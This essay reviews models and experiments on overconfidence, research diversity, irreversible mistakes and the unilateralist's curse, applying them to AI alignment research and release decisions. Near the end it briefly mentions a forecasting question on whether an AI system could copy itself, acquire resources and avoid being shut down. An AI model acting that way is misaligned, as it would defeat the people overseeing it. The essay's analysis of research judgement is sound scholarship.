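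Researchers often handle this kind of ambiguity by making an assumption. To learn how class size affects test scores, for example, they might assume that schools assigned pupils to classes at random. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2025) models a researcher who accepts a study if such an assumption seems plausible enough, then updates her beliefs as if the assumption were exactly true. She ends up certain of a wrong answer in most versions of the model that meet the paper's conditions.

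In one example, an experiment measures the effect of interest plus some contamination. Suppose the true effect is 2, and contamination adds an average of 0.3 in the studies a researcher accepts. She becomes certain that the effect is 2.3. As she becomes more confident, her standards rise and she rejects more of the badly contaminated studies, but a bias remains because she still accepts slightly contaminated ones. In another example, she sees only the sum of two unknown quantities. She learns the sum correctly but becomes certain of a wrong value for each part.

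This researcher became overconfident by treating a convenient assumption as a fact, and every additional study made her more certain. In the formula, she assigns a result a large likelihood ratio when the true ratio is close to 1. Ellis and Spiegler note that in most of their examples she could avoid the error by combining studies with different, known amounts of contamination to work out both the effect and the contamination. Their model rules this out because researchers usually judge each study separately.

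### When experience makes beliefs worse

Overconfidence in one belief can also lead people to false conclusions about other things. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models someone who overestimates her ability and is certain that she is right. When her team does worse than she expected, she concludes that her colleagues are less talented than she thought. She then takes more control, which makes the team do worse still, and she blames her colleagues again.

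In a simplified version of one of their examples, the team's score is the manager's ability plus her colleagues' ability, minus half of her error in choosing how closely to supervise them. Both abilities are 0, but she is certain that hers is 1. At first she supervises her colleagues correctly and the team scores 0, although she expected 1. If she could not change how she supervised them, she would eventually rate their ability at about −0.7. But she adjusts her supervision as her rating of them falls, so the rating eventually reaches −2 and the team's score falls to −1.

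At that point her beliefs fit the evidence perfectly. She expects 1 from herself and −2 from her colleagues, a total of −1, which is the team's average score. Heidhues and colleagues prove that even unlimited data would give her no statistical sign of an error. Her rating of her colleagues and the team's score both fall further when misjudged supervision does more harm. If each point of misjudged supervision took 0.8 points off the team's score instead of 0.5, the rating would end at −5 and the score at −4.

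A researcher who is certain her method works could make a similar mistake about anything she adjusts after a disappointing result, such as her training data. She would keep changing the data and take the poor results that followed as confirmation that the data had been the problem.

The spiral doesn't always happen. If the right way to act depended only on the team's combined ability, the manager's two errors would cancel out and she would act correctly. Underconfidence is also much less dangerous, because an underconfident person's mistaken adjustments soon produce results that pull her beliefs back towards the truth. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory with an experiment in which letting biased people gather new information sometimes made their beliefs worse.

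The case for overconfident researchers relies on their persistence, but another result from Heidhues and colleagues complicates that case. The manager may stay with her task too long at first, but as her opinion of everything around her falls, she may give it up too easily and move to another. A researcher who is very confident in her own talent could therefore blame the tools or the team and drop a neglected agenda if she lacks confidence in the agenda itself.

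Experience can also remove overconfidence quickly. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) models people who work harder when they are more confident. If they believe that effort reliably improves outcomes, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence. If they believe that effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident on average, because someone who can attribute a failure to bad luck has less reason to question her own ability.

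### Communities that stop listening

Colleagues can correct a mistaken researcher only if she takes their results seriously. Allen Steere, who first identified Lyme disease in the 1970s, later warned that doctors were diagnosing it too readily and prescribing harmful courses of antibiotics. By the 1990s, patients were sending him death threats. Doctors still disagree about whether the infection can survive a short course of treatment. Both sides seem to want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's evidence.

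O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, add this kind of distrust to a model much like Zollman's. Everyone sees all the results, but each researcher gives less weight to results from people whose credences differ from hers. At one level of distrust, for example, a researcher with a credence of 30% ignores anyone above 80%. Across all the settings they tried, half of the simulations ended with the community permanently divided, 40% with agreement on the better method, and 10% with agreement on the worse one. Without distrust, every simulation ended in agreement.

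Small differences grow because the same result moves a sympathetic colleague more than a sceptical one. O'Connor and Weatherall describe two researchers with credences of 60% and 30%. After the first reports a success with the new method, their credences might rise to 88% and 45%. The gap has widened from 30 points to 43, so the second researcher trusts the next report even less.

Clearer evidence reduces this polarisation but doesn't prevent it when distrust is severe. When distrust is milder and never reduces anyone's influence to zero, the community still agrees eventually but takes two or three times as long. Alignment researchers might face both delays, since weak results take longer to persuade anyone and distrust makes each result even less persuasive.

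*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) suggests that what researchers tell one another also matters. Its model simulates chemists choosing between phlogiston and oxygen as explanations of combustion. When the evidence changes to favour oxygen, the chemists take time to switch, because the new observations have to outweigh the earlier support for phlogiston. Confidence can therefore delay correction even if the evidence once justified it.

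In another experiment, half of the simulated chemists see only how much gas a burning substance takes up, a measurement for which the two theories make the same average prediction. The others see whether the substance gains or loses mass, for which the theories' predictions differ. If the chemists tell one another only what each theory predicts, the two groups settle on opposite theories. If they also say how strongly they support each theory, both groups settle on oxygen.

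This seems to conflict with the model by Justin and colleagues, in which groups that averaged their opinions did worse unless their members also explored. But in that model, all the researchers shared the same data, so an opinion carried no extra information. In the combustion model, chemists can learn from each other's opinions about evidence they cannot see themselves. A researcher who ignores her colleagues' opinions therefore loses more when they have information she lacks.

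### When apparent success misleads everyone

All of these researchers could in principle have learned from someone with better evidence, but in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* nobody has access to the truth. The simulations place between 20 and 200 scientists in an artificial world with patches of regular structure surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that predicts what she will observe. The scientists run 2,500 experiments in total, share data, and copy parts of one another's theories.

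The simulated scientists can check their theories only against the data they have, but the people running the simulation can also test them against the simulated world itself. Across 2,301 simulations, the theories became much worse as the world became more complex, but the scientists' opinion of them hardly changed. One cause of this mismatch was overfitting, in which a theory matches accidents of the data used to develop it and then fails on new data.

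The simulations varied how strongly simulated scientists preferred to copy colleagues who seemed successful. A strong preference improved the worst quarter of theories, harmed the best quarter and made little difference to the average. When a computer search chose the habits that made theories look most successful, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success, compared with communities given random settings.

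These results support part of the argument for stubborn researchers. Communities whose members were less eager to copy apparent success kept a wider range of theories and found better ones. But scientists in those communities, like those in the others, overrated their theories, and they could not tell from what they observed by how much, or which theories were good.

All the scientists in a given simulation had the same habits, so the model doesn't show whether a few stubborn people would help an otherwise imitative community. The size of the gap also depends on how the simulated world was set up, and real alignment tests could be more or less informative than the simulated evidence.

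### Whether stubbornness is worth its cost

Weak evidence also makes overconfidence more useful, so the points above don't show that it is harmful overall. Rosenstock and colleagues found that diversity helps most when methods are hard to tell apart, because a run of bad luck can then lead sensible researchers to give up a sound agenda.

If a claim is true, the chance that the evidence against it ever reaches a ratio of *k* to 1 is at most 1 in *k*. Of the two researchers who quit when their confidence falls to 20%, the one who starts at 50% therefore has at most a 25% chance of ever abandoning a sound agenda, and the one who starts at 95% has at most about a 1.3% chance. The overconfident researcher's advantage is thus at most about 25 percentage points, however weak the evidence is, but there is no limit on the time she may spend on a mistaken agenda.

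Very weak evidence can also make the advantage small over a fixed period. Take the results that are disappointing 60% of the time if the agenda is mistaken and 50% of the time if it is sound. After ten years and twenty results, the researcher who started at 50% has a 4% chance of having quit if the agenda is sound and a 19% chance if it is mistaken. The researcher who started at 95% cannot have quit by then in either case, so her greater confidence has kept her from abandoning a sound agenda 4% of the time and a mistaken one 19% of the time.

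If half of such agendas really are sound, she keeps more than four mistaken ones going for every sound one she saves. A community should still accept many failures for one success when persisting with a mistaken agenda costs only a few salaries and a sound one might solve an important problem. The tradeoff becomes a bad one if other people rely on the mistaken agendas in the meantime.

Stubbornness is most likely to help when evidence is rare but informative. If a result with a ratio of 3 arrived every two years, the researcher who started at 95% would need eight years of unfavourable results to quit, and her colleague would need four. Her field could probably accept that four-year delay. Weak evidence is also tolerable if there is plenty of it and the tests don't share a flaw. With 200 of the noisy results a year, even the more confident researcher would usually abandon a mistaken agenda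 in little more than a year.

If results are both weak and rare, a researcher may spend her whole career on a mistake. A flaw shared by all the tests is worse, because neither time nor more results from those tests will reveal it, and her colleagues are no more likely to notice it than she is. Someone who stubbornly insists on a different kind of test could then be very useful, even if they are wrong about the agenda they hope it will support.

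## Formal models: what changes when a mistake cannot be undone

In the models so far, a researcher who chooses the wrong method can always switch to the better one later. Switching is impossible if the mistake is fatal, as it may be when someone compares two unfamiliar mushrooms by eating them.

Computer scientists call a situation a trap if no later choice leads out of it. Most mathematical guarantees about learning by trial and error assume that there are no traps. Some assume that the learner can get from any situation to any other, while others assume that it regularly returns to the start. Bandit problems have no traps by definition, because every option is available in every round.

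When a mistake cannot be undone, trial and error can fail completely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing shows the learner which is which. No rule can guarantee a good result, because the learner gets no evidence until it is too late to use it.

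Theorists generally judge a learner by whether mistakes become a smaller and smaller share of its choices, which doesn't reflect this danger. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million choices does well by that standard, with an error rate of 0.1%. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

### Learners that try everything

Exploring enough to be sure of doing well in the end can make disaster almost inevitable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that is guaranteed, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, to eventually act about as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. Assuming that the actual world never offers rewards close to the maximum forever, they prove that with probability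 1 the agent either is destroyed or loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities.

The proof first shows that the agent can never permanently give up any course of action, because in some possible world one more attempt would bring the highest reward forever, and the guarantee covers that world too. So if an opportunity keeps recurring, and the chance of destruction from taking it never falls below some fixed level above zero, the agent will keep taking it until destruction occurs.

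The guarantee is also weak. An agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies it, because it can do no better from there. Even so, an agent that meets the guarantee cannot stay both safe and capable.

One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although he worried he might be missing a great deal. Cohen and colleagues think an artificial agent could reasonably make the same choice and stop exploring once the risk outweighs the likely benefit. It might then never find the best option.

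No research community explores forever or has such a guarantee, so the theorem doesn't imply that a community will destroy itself. But it weakens the case for stubborn researchers, which relies on someone continuing to try each method. If trying a method can lead into a trap, a community that tries every method thoroughly is more likely to end up in one.

### Learning from someone who already knows

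People rarely learn which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them, because they can ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that at each step either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The agent never sees how risky an action was, and its score is the probability that it gets through every step without a catastrophe.

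Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, so that advice about one group is useless for the others. An agent that rarely asks will keep encountering situations from groups it has no advice about, and it can only guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks accumulate.

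The second result shows when asking for help works. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation must be likely to be safe in similar ones. The agent can then usually rely on what it has learned, and ask only when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about. Over enough time, it becomes almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less. The 2025 paper extends this to earning high rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe, again with no chance to start over.

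An overconfident agent would lose this protection if it treated unfamiliar situations as familiar and so failed to ask its mentor. Alignment researchers may also have no mentor to ask. The agent is only about as safe as its mentor, and no one has yet aligned a system far more capable than people. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

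### The value of waiting

Sometimes the missing advice will arrive later. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, define option value as the gain from keeping a choice open long enough to learn more about it. In the 1970s, for example, a botanist found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year without replanting, in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. Fisher and Krutilla estimated very roughly that a successful hybrid could save American farmers $4 billion a year. Those savings might have been lost if the area had been developed sooner.

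The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million, but there is a 20% chance that the valley it would flood contains a plant worth $400 million. Flooding the valley now gains $20 million on average. A one-year survey would settle whether the plant is there, but building the dam a year later would reduce its value to $90 million. There is an 80% chance that the survey finds nothing and the dam is built. Otherwise the valley is left alone and nothing is gained. Waiting is therefore worth $72 million on average.

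An overconfident planner who gives the plant only a 1% chance would flood the valley now, because she expects to gain $96 million by doing so and about $89 million by waiting. Anyone who puts the chance below about 3% will make the same choice. If the evidence supports a 20% chance, that choice costs $52 million on average compared with waiting.

Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings information. If the survey could not detect the plant, the planner would build the dam a year late and gain $10 million on average instead of $20 million. This limits how far the argument applies to alignment. Weak evidence makes a developer more likely to be wrong about a system, but it also reduces what the developer learns by waiting. Waiting a year has little option value if the developer only repeats the same uninformative tests, though it might have a lot if the developer uses the time to develop a better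 test.

The result is firmest for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to build. Economists have disagreed about how far it extends to choices of degree, such as how much of the valley to flood. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it holds widely and that the real exceptions are special cases.

### What to study and what to release

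A confident alignment researcher may influence both what her field studies and which systems developers release. The more people's judgments vary, the more likely it is that at least one of them will act on an idea the others reject. This makes diversity attractive for research, but dangerous for release decisions, where a single mistake may be impossible to undo.

Suppose five agendas each have an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. One success could be enough, because everyone could then adopt it. If overconfident researchers are the only people willing to pursue four of the five, they raise the field's chance from 10% to 41%.

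They have done so only if people can tell which agenda works. If nobody can, a developer who picks one of the five at random still has a 10% chance of picking a sound one. If sound agendas were three times as likely as unsound ones to pass a test, passing it would raise an agenda's chance of being sound from 10% to only 25%.

Now suppose that five developers each have a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous system is again about 41%. A research field needs only one good idea among many, but one wrong judgment about release is enough to cause harm. If overconfidence doubled each developer's chance of error to 20%, the chance of a release would rise to 67%. It would rise about as much if four developers stayed at 10% and one went up to 50%.

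Independence also raises both the chance that at least one agenda succeeds and the chance that at least one developer releases something dangerous. If all five agendas depended on the same idea and succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would fall to 10%, so the field benefits from having different agendas. The chance of a dangerous release would also fall to 10% if all five developers made the same errors, but a shared error would lead all five to release at once.

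Not every release is a trap, because a developer can withdraw a system that runs on its own computers. But nobody can recall every copy of a system that people have downloaded, and withdrawing a system doesn't undo harm it has already done. People also disagree about how much developers learn from releases they can withdraw.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced them but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate how, when any one member of a group can act for everyone, the person with the most favourable opinion of the action decides.

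In their model, each of *N* well-meaning people estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if her estimate is positive. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the formula behind the 41% figures. Suppose an action's true value is −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but in a group of five, at least one would do so about 58% of the time.

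The problem in this model arises because the highest estimate determines what happens, even though the estimates are right on average and nobody is selfish or overconfident. Overconfidence makes the problem worse if it raises the highest estimate or leads someone to ignore what others' decisions not to act imply.

That restraint can be informative, as the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains. A thoughtful person notices that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably think it's a bad idea and she may have missed something. But if everyone reasoned this way and held back regardless of their opinion, their restraint would reveal nothing. The post finds a stable compromise in which people with a favourable opinion act only some of the time.

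In one of its examples, fifteen people each have a 75% chance of judging an action correctly, and good and bad actions are equally likely. If each person follows her own opinion, there is about a 99% chance that somebody will take a given harmful action. Under the compromise, each person who favours the action takes it only about 15% of the time, and that chance falls to about 43%. A majority vote reduces it to about 2%. Someone who thinks her judgment is far better than everyone else's would see little reason to hold back or accept the vote.

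Bostrom and colleagues also favour majority votes, among other remedies. If the five developers with a 10% error rate voted, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 41% to just under 1%, provided they all accepted the result and their errors were independent. But a vote among those able to act may be biased towards action, since others may be unable to act only because they thought the project a bad idea and never pursued it. Similarly, people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to run companies that build it, so they would have no vote on its release.

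One objection to deferring to the group is that past experience does not clearly support it, which Bostrom and colleagues admit and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. The objection is also weaker when a mistake could be both very large and permanent, because a good record over many smaller decisions cannot make up for it.

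### Keeping overconfidence out of release decisions

Someone could accept all this and still defend overconfidence in research. Researchers could be stubborn about what to study, while people with more accurate credences decide what to release. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" fits this arrangement. A researcher could remain certain that her agenda will succeed, spend twenty years on it and still accept a release board's decision to reject her system.

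This works well when the research is harmless. For example, the experiments that trained AI systems to debate mathematics problems would have endangered nobody, no matter how confident the researchers were that debate would work.

It works less well when the people who develop a method also report on its success and advise on release. Suppose a researcher tells the board that she is 95% sure a system is safe, when her evidence supports only 70%. The board could correct for this if it knew how much she exaggerates, but it would need a record of her earlier predictions and their outcomes, and a field with weak feedback has few such records.

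Her confidence can also distort the evidence before the board sees it. Suppose a safe system always passes a certain test and an unsafe one passes half the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a board that began at even odds should become 67% confident that the system is safe. But suppose the researcher is so sure of her system that she blames any failure on the test. Without meaning to mislead anyone, she runs the test up to three times and reports only the pass. An unsafe system would then produce a pass 87.5% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1.14 and the board should be only 53% confident. If the board doesn't know that she reruns failed tests, it will still be 67% confident.

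The board could avoid this problem by having someone else run the tests and record every attempt. It would be harder to find outsiders who understand the system well enough to choose the right tests. The people who know most about an agenda are usually those who believed in it enough to spend years on it, while the doubters have often moved on to other work. A separate board staffed by the agenda's supporters would offer little protection, even if none of them had worked on the system under review.

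### When no time is left for the alternative

The choice of what to study can also become irreversible, even if nobody releases anything. Wu and O'Connor point out that adopting the best available theory can close off routes to better ones, and that a laboratory's equipment and ideas make it hard for the laboratory to change topic. They describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six developed technologies by building on earlier ones. Teams whose members all saw one another's innovations failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them.

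A deadline can have the same effect. Suppose a field will have to rely on some alignment method in ten years, and the best alternative to its main agenda would take six years to develop. If the main agenda is mistaken, the field has four years to find out. If two results arrive each year, as in the earlier example, each with a ratio of 1.2 against the agenda, a researcher who started at 50% would quit after four years, just in time, but one who started at 95% would take twelve years to quit. If the second researcher controlled most of the field's money and staff, the alternative would not be ready by the deadline, even if she was willing to admit her mistake afterwards.

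The same stubbornness would be valuable if she were one of the few people working on the alternative. If the field gave up its main agenda after eight years, the two years left would be too few to start the alternative from scratch, but she might already have finished it. Employing her would have kept that option open, much as not flooding the valley did.

The harm an overconfident researcher does therefore depends partly on how many people follow her. A funder could support several small, overconfident teams, as long as none of them can take the money and people the others need. That limit may be hard to maintain, because a confident team will try to persuade everyone to join it.

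## Studies of people: whether feedback corrects overconfidence

Wu and O'Connor cite an experiment in which less connected teams reached more advanced technologies. In that experiment, reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students in Montpellier play a computer game in groups of six, with the task of developing a remedy for a virtual virus.

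Each player began with six ingredients and had 72 tries, combining three ingredients at a time. Every combination earned a score, and two of the 56 possible combinations also produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and B1 to B2 and then B3. To go further, a player needed both A3 and B3, so a group had to follow both paths and then bring them together.

In half of the 24 groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies and scores after each try. The other twelve groups were each divided into three pairs, which worked separately for 36 tries before players took turns making short visits to another pair. Seven of the divided groups found both A3 and B3, and all seven combined them. None of the undivided groups found both. If the arrangement made no difference, all seven successes would fall in the same kind of group less than 1% of the time.

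The fully connected groups scored higher at first. But when someone found a useful ingredient, players who could see it usually adopted it within two tries, so the whole group went down one path. These groups produced their best remedies after 35 tries on average and then stopped improving. Going back to the other path would have lowered their scores for a while, and nobody could see that it would raise them later.

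Working separately did not guarantee that pairs would try different paths. In three of the five divided groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path. If each pair is equally likely to take either path, this will happen in a quarter of groups. A player with an unjustified preference for the other path could have helped those groups succeed, provided that she eventually shared what she found.

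### Why another experiment found the opposite

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding position. The map had many peaks of different heights, so a group could settle on a mediocre one. Even so, groups did better when information spread quickly among them than when it spread slowly.

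One reason for the difference is that players could jump from any position on this map to any other, so a single lucky guess could rescue a group that had settled on the wrong peak. In the remedy game, nobody could reach A3 without first finding A1 and A2. Derex and Boyd think their game is closer to how technology develops. It may also be closer to alignment research, where an agenda can need years of preliminary work before it produces anything useful.

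Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, offer another explanation. Unlike the simulated agents in most models, the players in Mason and Watts's experiments kept trying different things even when they could see everyone's results. In a later experiment that the review describes, people used what they knew about their neighbours' searches to avoid repeating them. Groups like these already have the diversity that poor communication would otherwise provide.

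An experiment with data scientists fits this explanation. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which participants tried to improve statistical models. Participants could adopt a new solution only if it scored better than their own, so they could not deliberately explore one that looked worse. The groups with slower communication found better solutions in every competition.

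What people communicate also seems to matter. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which fast communication hurt groups whose members copied the best performer they could see, but helped groups whose members copied what most of the colleagues they sampled were doing. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models agents who can also combine their different skills to find solutions they would not find alone. In that model, sparse networks do better when agents mostly copy, and dense networks do better when they mostly collaborate. A field that keeps its teams apart can therefore miss solutions that require combined skills, and a researcher too sure of her own agenda to collaborate may cause a similar loss.

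These experiments varied who could see whose results. None varied how confident people were, so they support the case for diversity much more than the case for overconfidence. The closest work on confidence itself, such as *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, again uses simulations. In these, agents who are reluctant to adopt each other's ideas help their group find better solutions.

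Researchers could test the idea on people by adapting the remedy game. They could tell one randomly chosen player in each fully connected group that the less popular path was better, then see whether the group found both A3 and B3. But players would still get a correct score seconds after each try, so the experiment would test overconfidence only where feedback is good.

Smaldino and colleagues also describe an older experiment relevant to the argument that overconfident people reveal what they know. Students met to choose the best candidate for a post, and each was given some facts that the others lacked. They mostly discussed the facts they all had, and the private ones did not affect who won. A student who was overconfident about her own information might have shared it, although the experiment did not test this.

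### Managers who stayed overconfident

The case for having overconfident people in a group assumes that evidence will eventually change their minds. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers at a chain of food and drink stores, who receive far more evidence about their own performance than most researchers do. The chain ranks them every quarter on profit, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's evaluation. Managers with better ranks earn larger bonuses, and a typical bonus is about 22% of base salary. Every manager receives a table showing everyone's rank and discusses it with a superior.

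Huffman and colleagues offered 239 managers about $22 each if they correctly predicted which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in. A third of those who answered predicted the top fifth, and about a tenth predicted the bottom fifth. In the end, 47% finished below the fifth they had predicted, and 17% finished above it.

Those errors alone do not prove overconfidence, because a manager might have had good reason for optimism and then been unlucky. Huffman and colleagues therefore used ranks from earlier quarters to calculate the most likely result for each of 77 managers with long enough records. Of these managers, 48% had predicted a better result than their record suggested, and 21% had predicted a worse one.

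The rankings were noisy but informative. A manager who finished in the bottom fifth had a 43% chance of finishing there again the next quarter and only a 5% chance of finishing in the top fifth. Yet managers with at least two years' experience predicted no better than newer ones. About 35% of the experienced managers chose the right fifth, compared with about 36% of the others.

Part of the explanation may be that managers misremember their results. Huffman and colleagues asked them to recall a rank they had learned roughly two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places of the correct rank. Of the managers, 56% remembered doing better than they had, and 24% remembered doing worse. The average answer was more than 30 places too favourable, in a company with roughly 300 stores. Managers who had finished at the top remembered their rank accurately.

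Managers with flattering memories were also more likely to make overconfident predictions, and the predictions followed the remembered rank more closely than the actual one. A new result may therefore do little to correct someone who remembers her past results as better than they were. The formula for correction time assumes that unfavourable results accumulate, so a researcher who forgets half of them needs twice as many to correct her overconfidence.

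Huffman and colleagues did not change anyone's memory, so they cannot say whether flattering memories cause overconfidence. Both could come from a wish to think well of oneself. They do cite a laboratory experiment by Florian Zimmermann, in which people remembered feedback on a test accurately just after receiving it but too favourably a month later. Conlon, an economist who studies memory and beliefs, lists later studies that also found biased memories alongside biased expectations, in their case about self-control and stock market returns.

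Managers who predicted a higher rank did tend to finish higher. The overconfident ones hired fewer assistant managers and, in a separate exercise, gave their employees less discretion. This resembles the manager in Heidhues and colleagues' model who takes too much control because she underrates her team. In the real stores, though, the overconfident managers performed no worse than the rest.

A researcher's confidence in her agenda differs from a store manager's confidence in herself. Anyone can look up the agenda's published results, and rivals will point out the bad ones. But the researcher receives no quarterly ranking of her agenda against others. She also decides which results count and how to describe them, so she can arrive at a flattering account more easily than a manager can. The longer the agenda goes without a clear result, the more she has to rely on her impression of how it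 has gone so far.

### When experience makes judgement reliable

Some professionals learn to judge well. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it, often without being able to explain how. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, try to explain the difference. They expected to disagree, because Klein had spent his career admiring experts such as fire commanders while Kahneman documented people's errors, but they mostly agreed. They conclude that people develop reliable intuitions only if their environment contains regular patterns and they get long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Nurses have both, but political forecasters have neither, because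 history is too irregular and each forecast takes years to check.

Feedback can also be rapid and misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he infected them because he did not wash his hands, and every success made him more confident. A researcher could make a similar mistake by training a system until it passes her test and then taking the pass as evidence that her theory of alignment is right.

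An expert may be skilled at one part of a job and not at another, as when an auditor is good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence among analysts and therapists, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Alignment researchers may be in the same position, because they find out within days whether a training method changes a model's behaviour and can become very good at predicting it. That gives them little practice at predicting whether the method will work on systems far more capable than any they have tested, but it may make them as confident as if they had practised this too.

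A researcher's confidence doesn't settle whether they are right, either. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality, so people become too sure when they have a lot of weak evidence that all points the same way. Ten tests with the same flaw would provide that kind of evidence. Other people then tend to trust the confident judgement too much.

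As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school clearly showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

His experience and the store managers' suggest that good feedback is necessary but may not be enough. Kahneman and Klein say that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer when they are wrong, tend to know the limits of their expertise. The store managers also had clear feedback and money at stake. One difference may be that forecasters are judged on their predictions, whereas the company paid managers for running stores well, not for predicting their own rank. If that matters, a field could reduce overconfidence by scoring researchers on their predictions as well as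 their discoveries.

Kahneman and Klein are writing mainly about intuition, so their conditions apply less directly to alignment research that relies on argument. A mathematician can prove something about a situation she has never encountered, and an alignment researcher can sometimes show by argument that an agenda will fail. But a researcher who has no such argument and relies on her sense of what is promising has little reason to trust it.

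Kahneman and Klein recommend one quick remedy, the premortem. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine the plan has ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down why. People tend to think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain, and the exercise lets them voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. An overconfident researcher could take part without giving up her enthusiasm.

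### People who disagree about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the institute's adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put it at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.12%.

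The participants read and discussed one another's arguments, and neither group moved much towards the other. This doesn't show that either group was overconfident, because a reasonable person would stay roughly where she was if the arguments were weak evidence or she had already heard them. But at least one group must have badly misjudged what the existing evidence supports, and weeks of discussion with capable opponents did not correct the error.

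The groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the leading candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' answers implied that one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

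Finding a question whose answer will bring two people closer to agreement is harder than it looks. Someone with consistent beliefs cannot expect evidence to move her in a particular direction, because if she did, she should already have moved. Suppose a concerned person's estimate is 20%, and it would rise to 25% if evaluators found the dangerous ability and fall to 15% if they did not. She considers the two results equally likely, so on average she expects to stay at 20%. A sceptic who gives the finding only a 10% chance expects her to fall to 16% on average. Each side can welcome the test because each expects it to persuade the other. If they agreed on how likely the finding was, neither could expect the test to narrow the gap on average.

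The size of the gap is another obstacle. To move from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. If she saw two results a year, each with a ratio of 1.2, this would take fifteen years, even if she weighed every result correctly and none pointed the other way.

The groups were closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covered more kinds of harm than the shorter-term one, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But much of the dispute seems to have been about how soon AI could do such damage, which still matters a lot to anyone deciding what to work on now.

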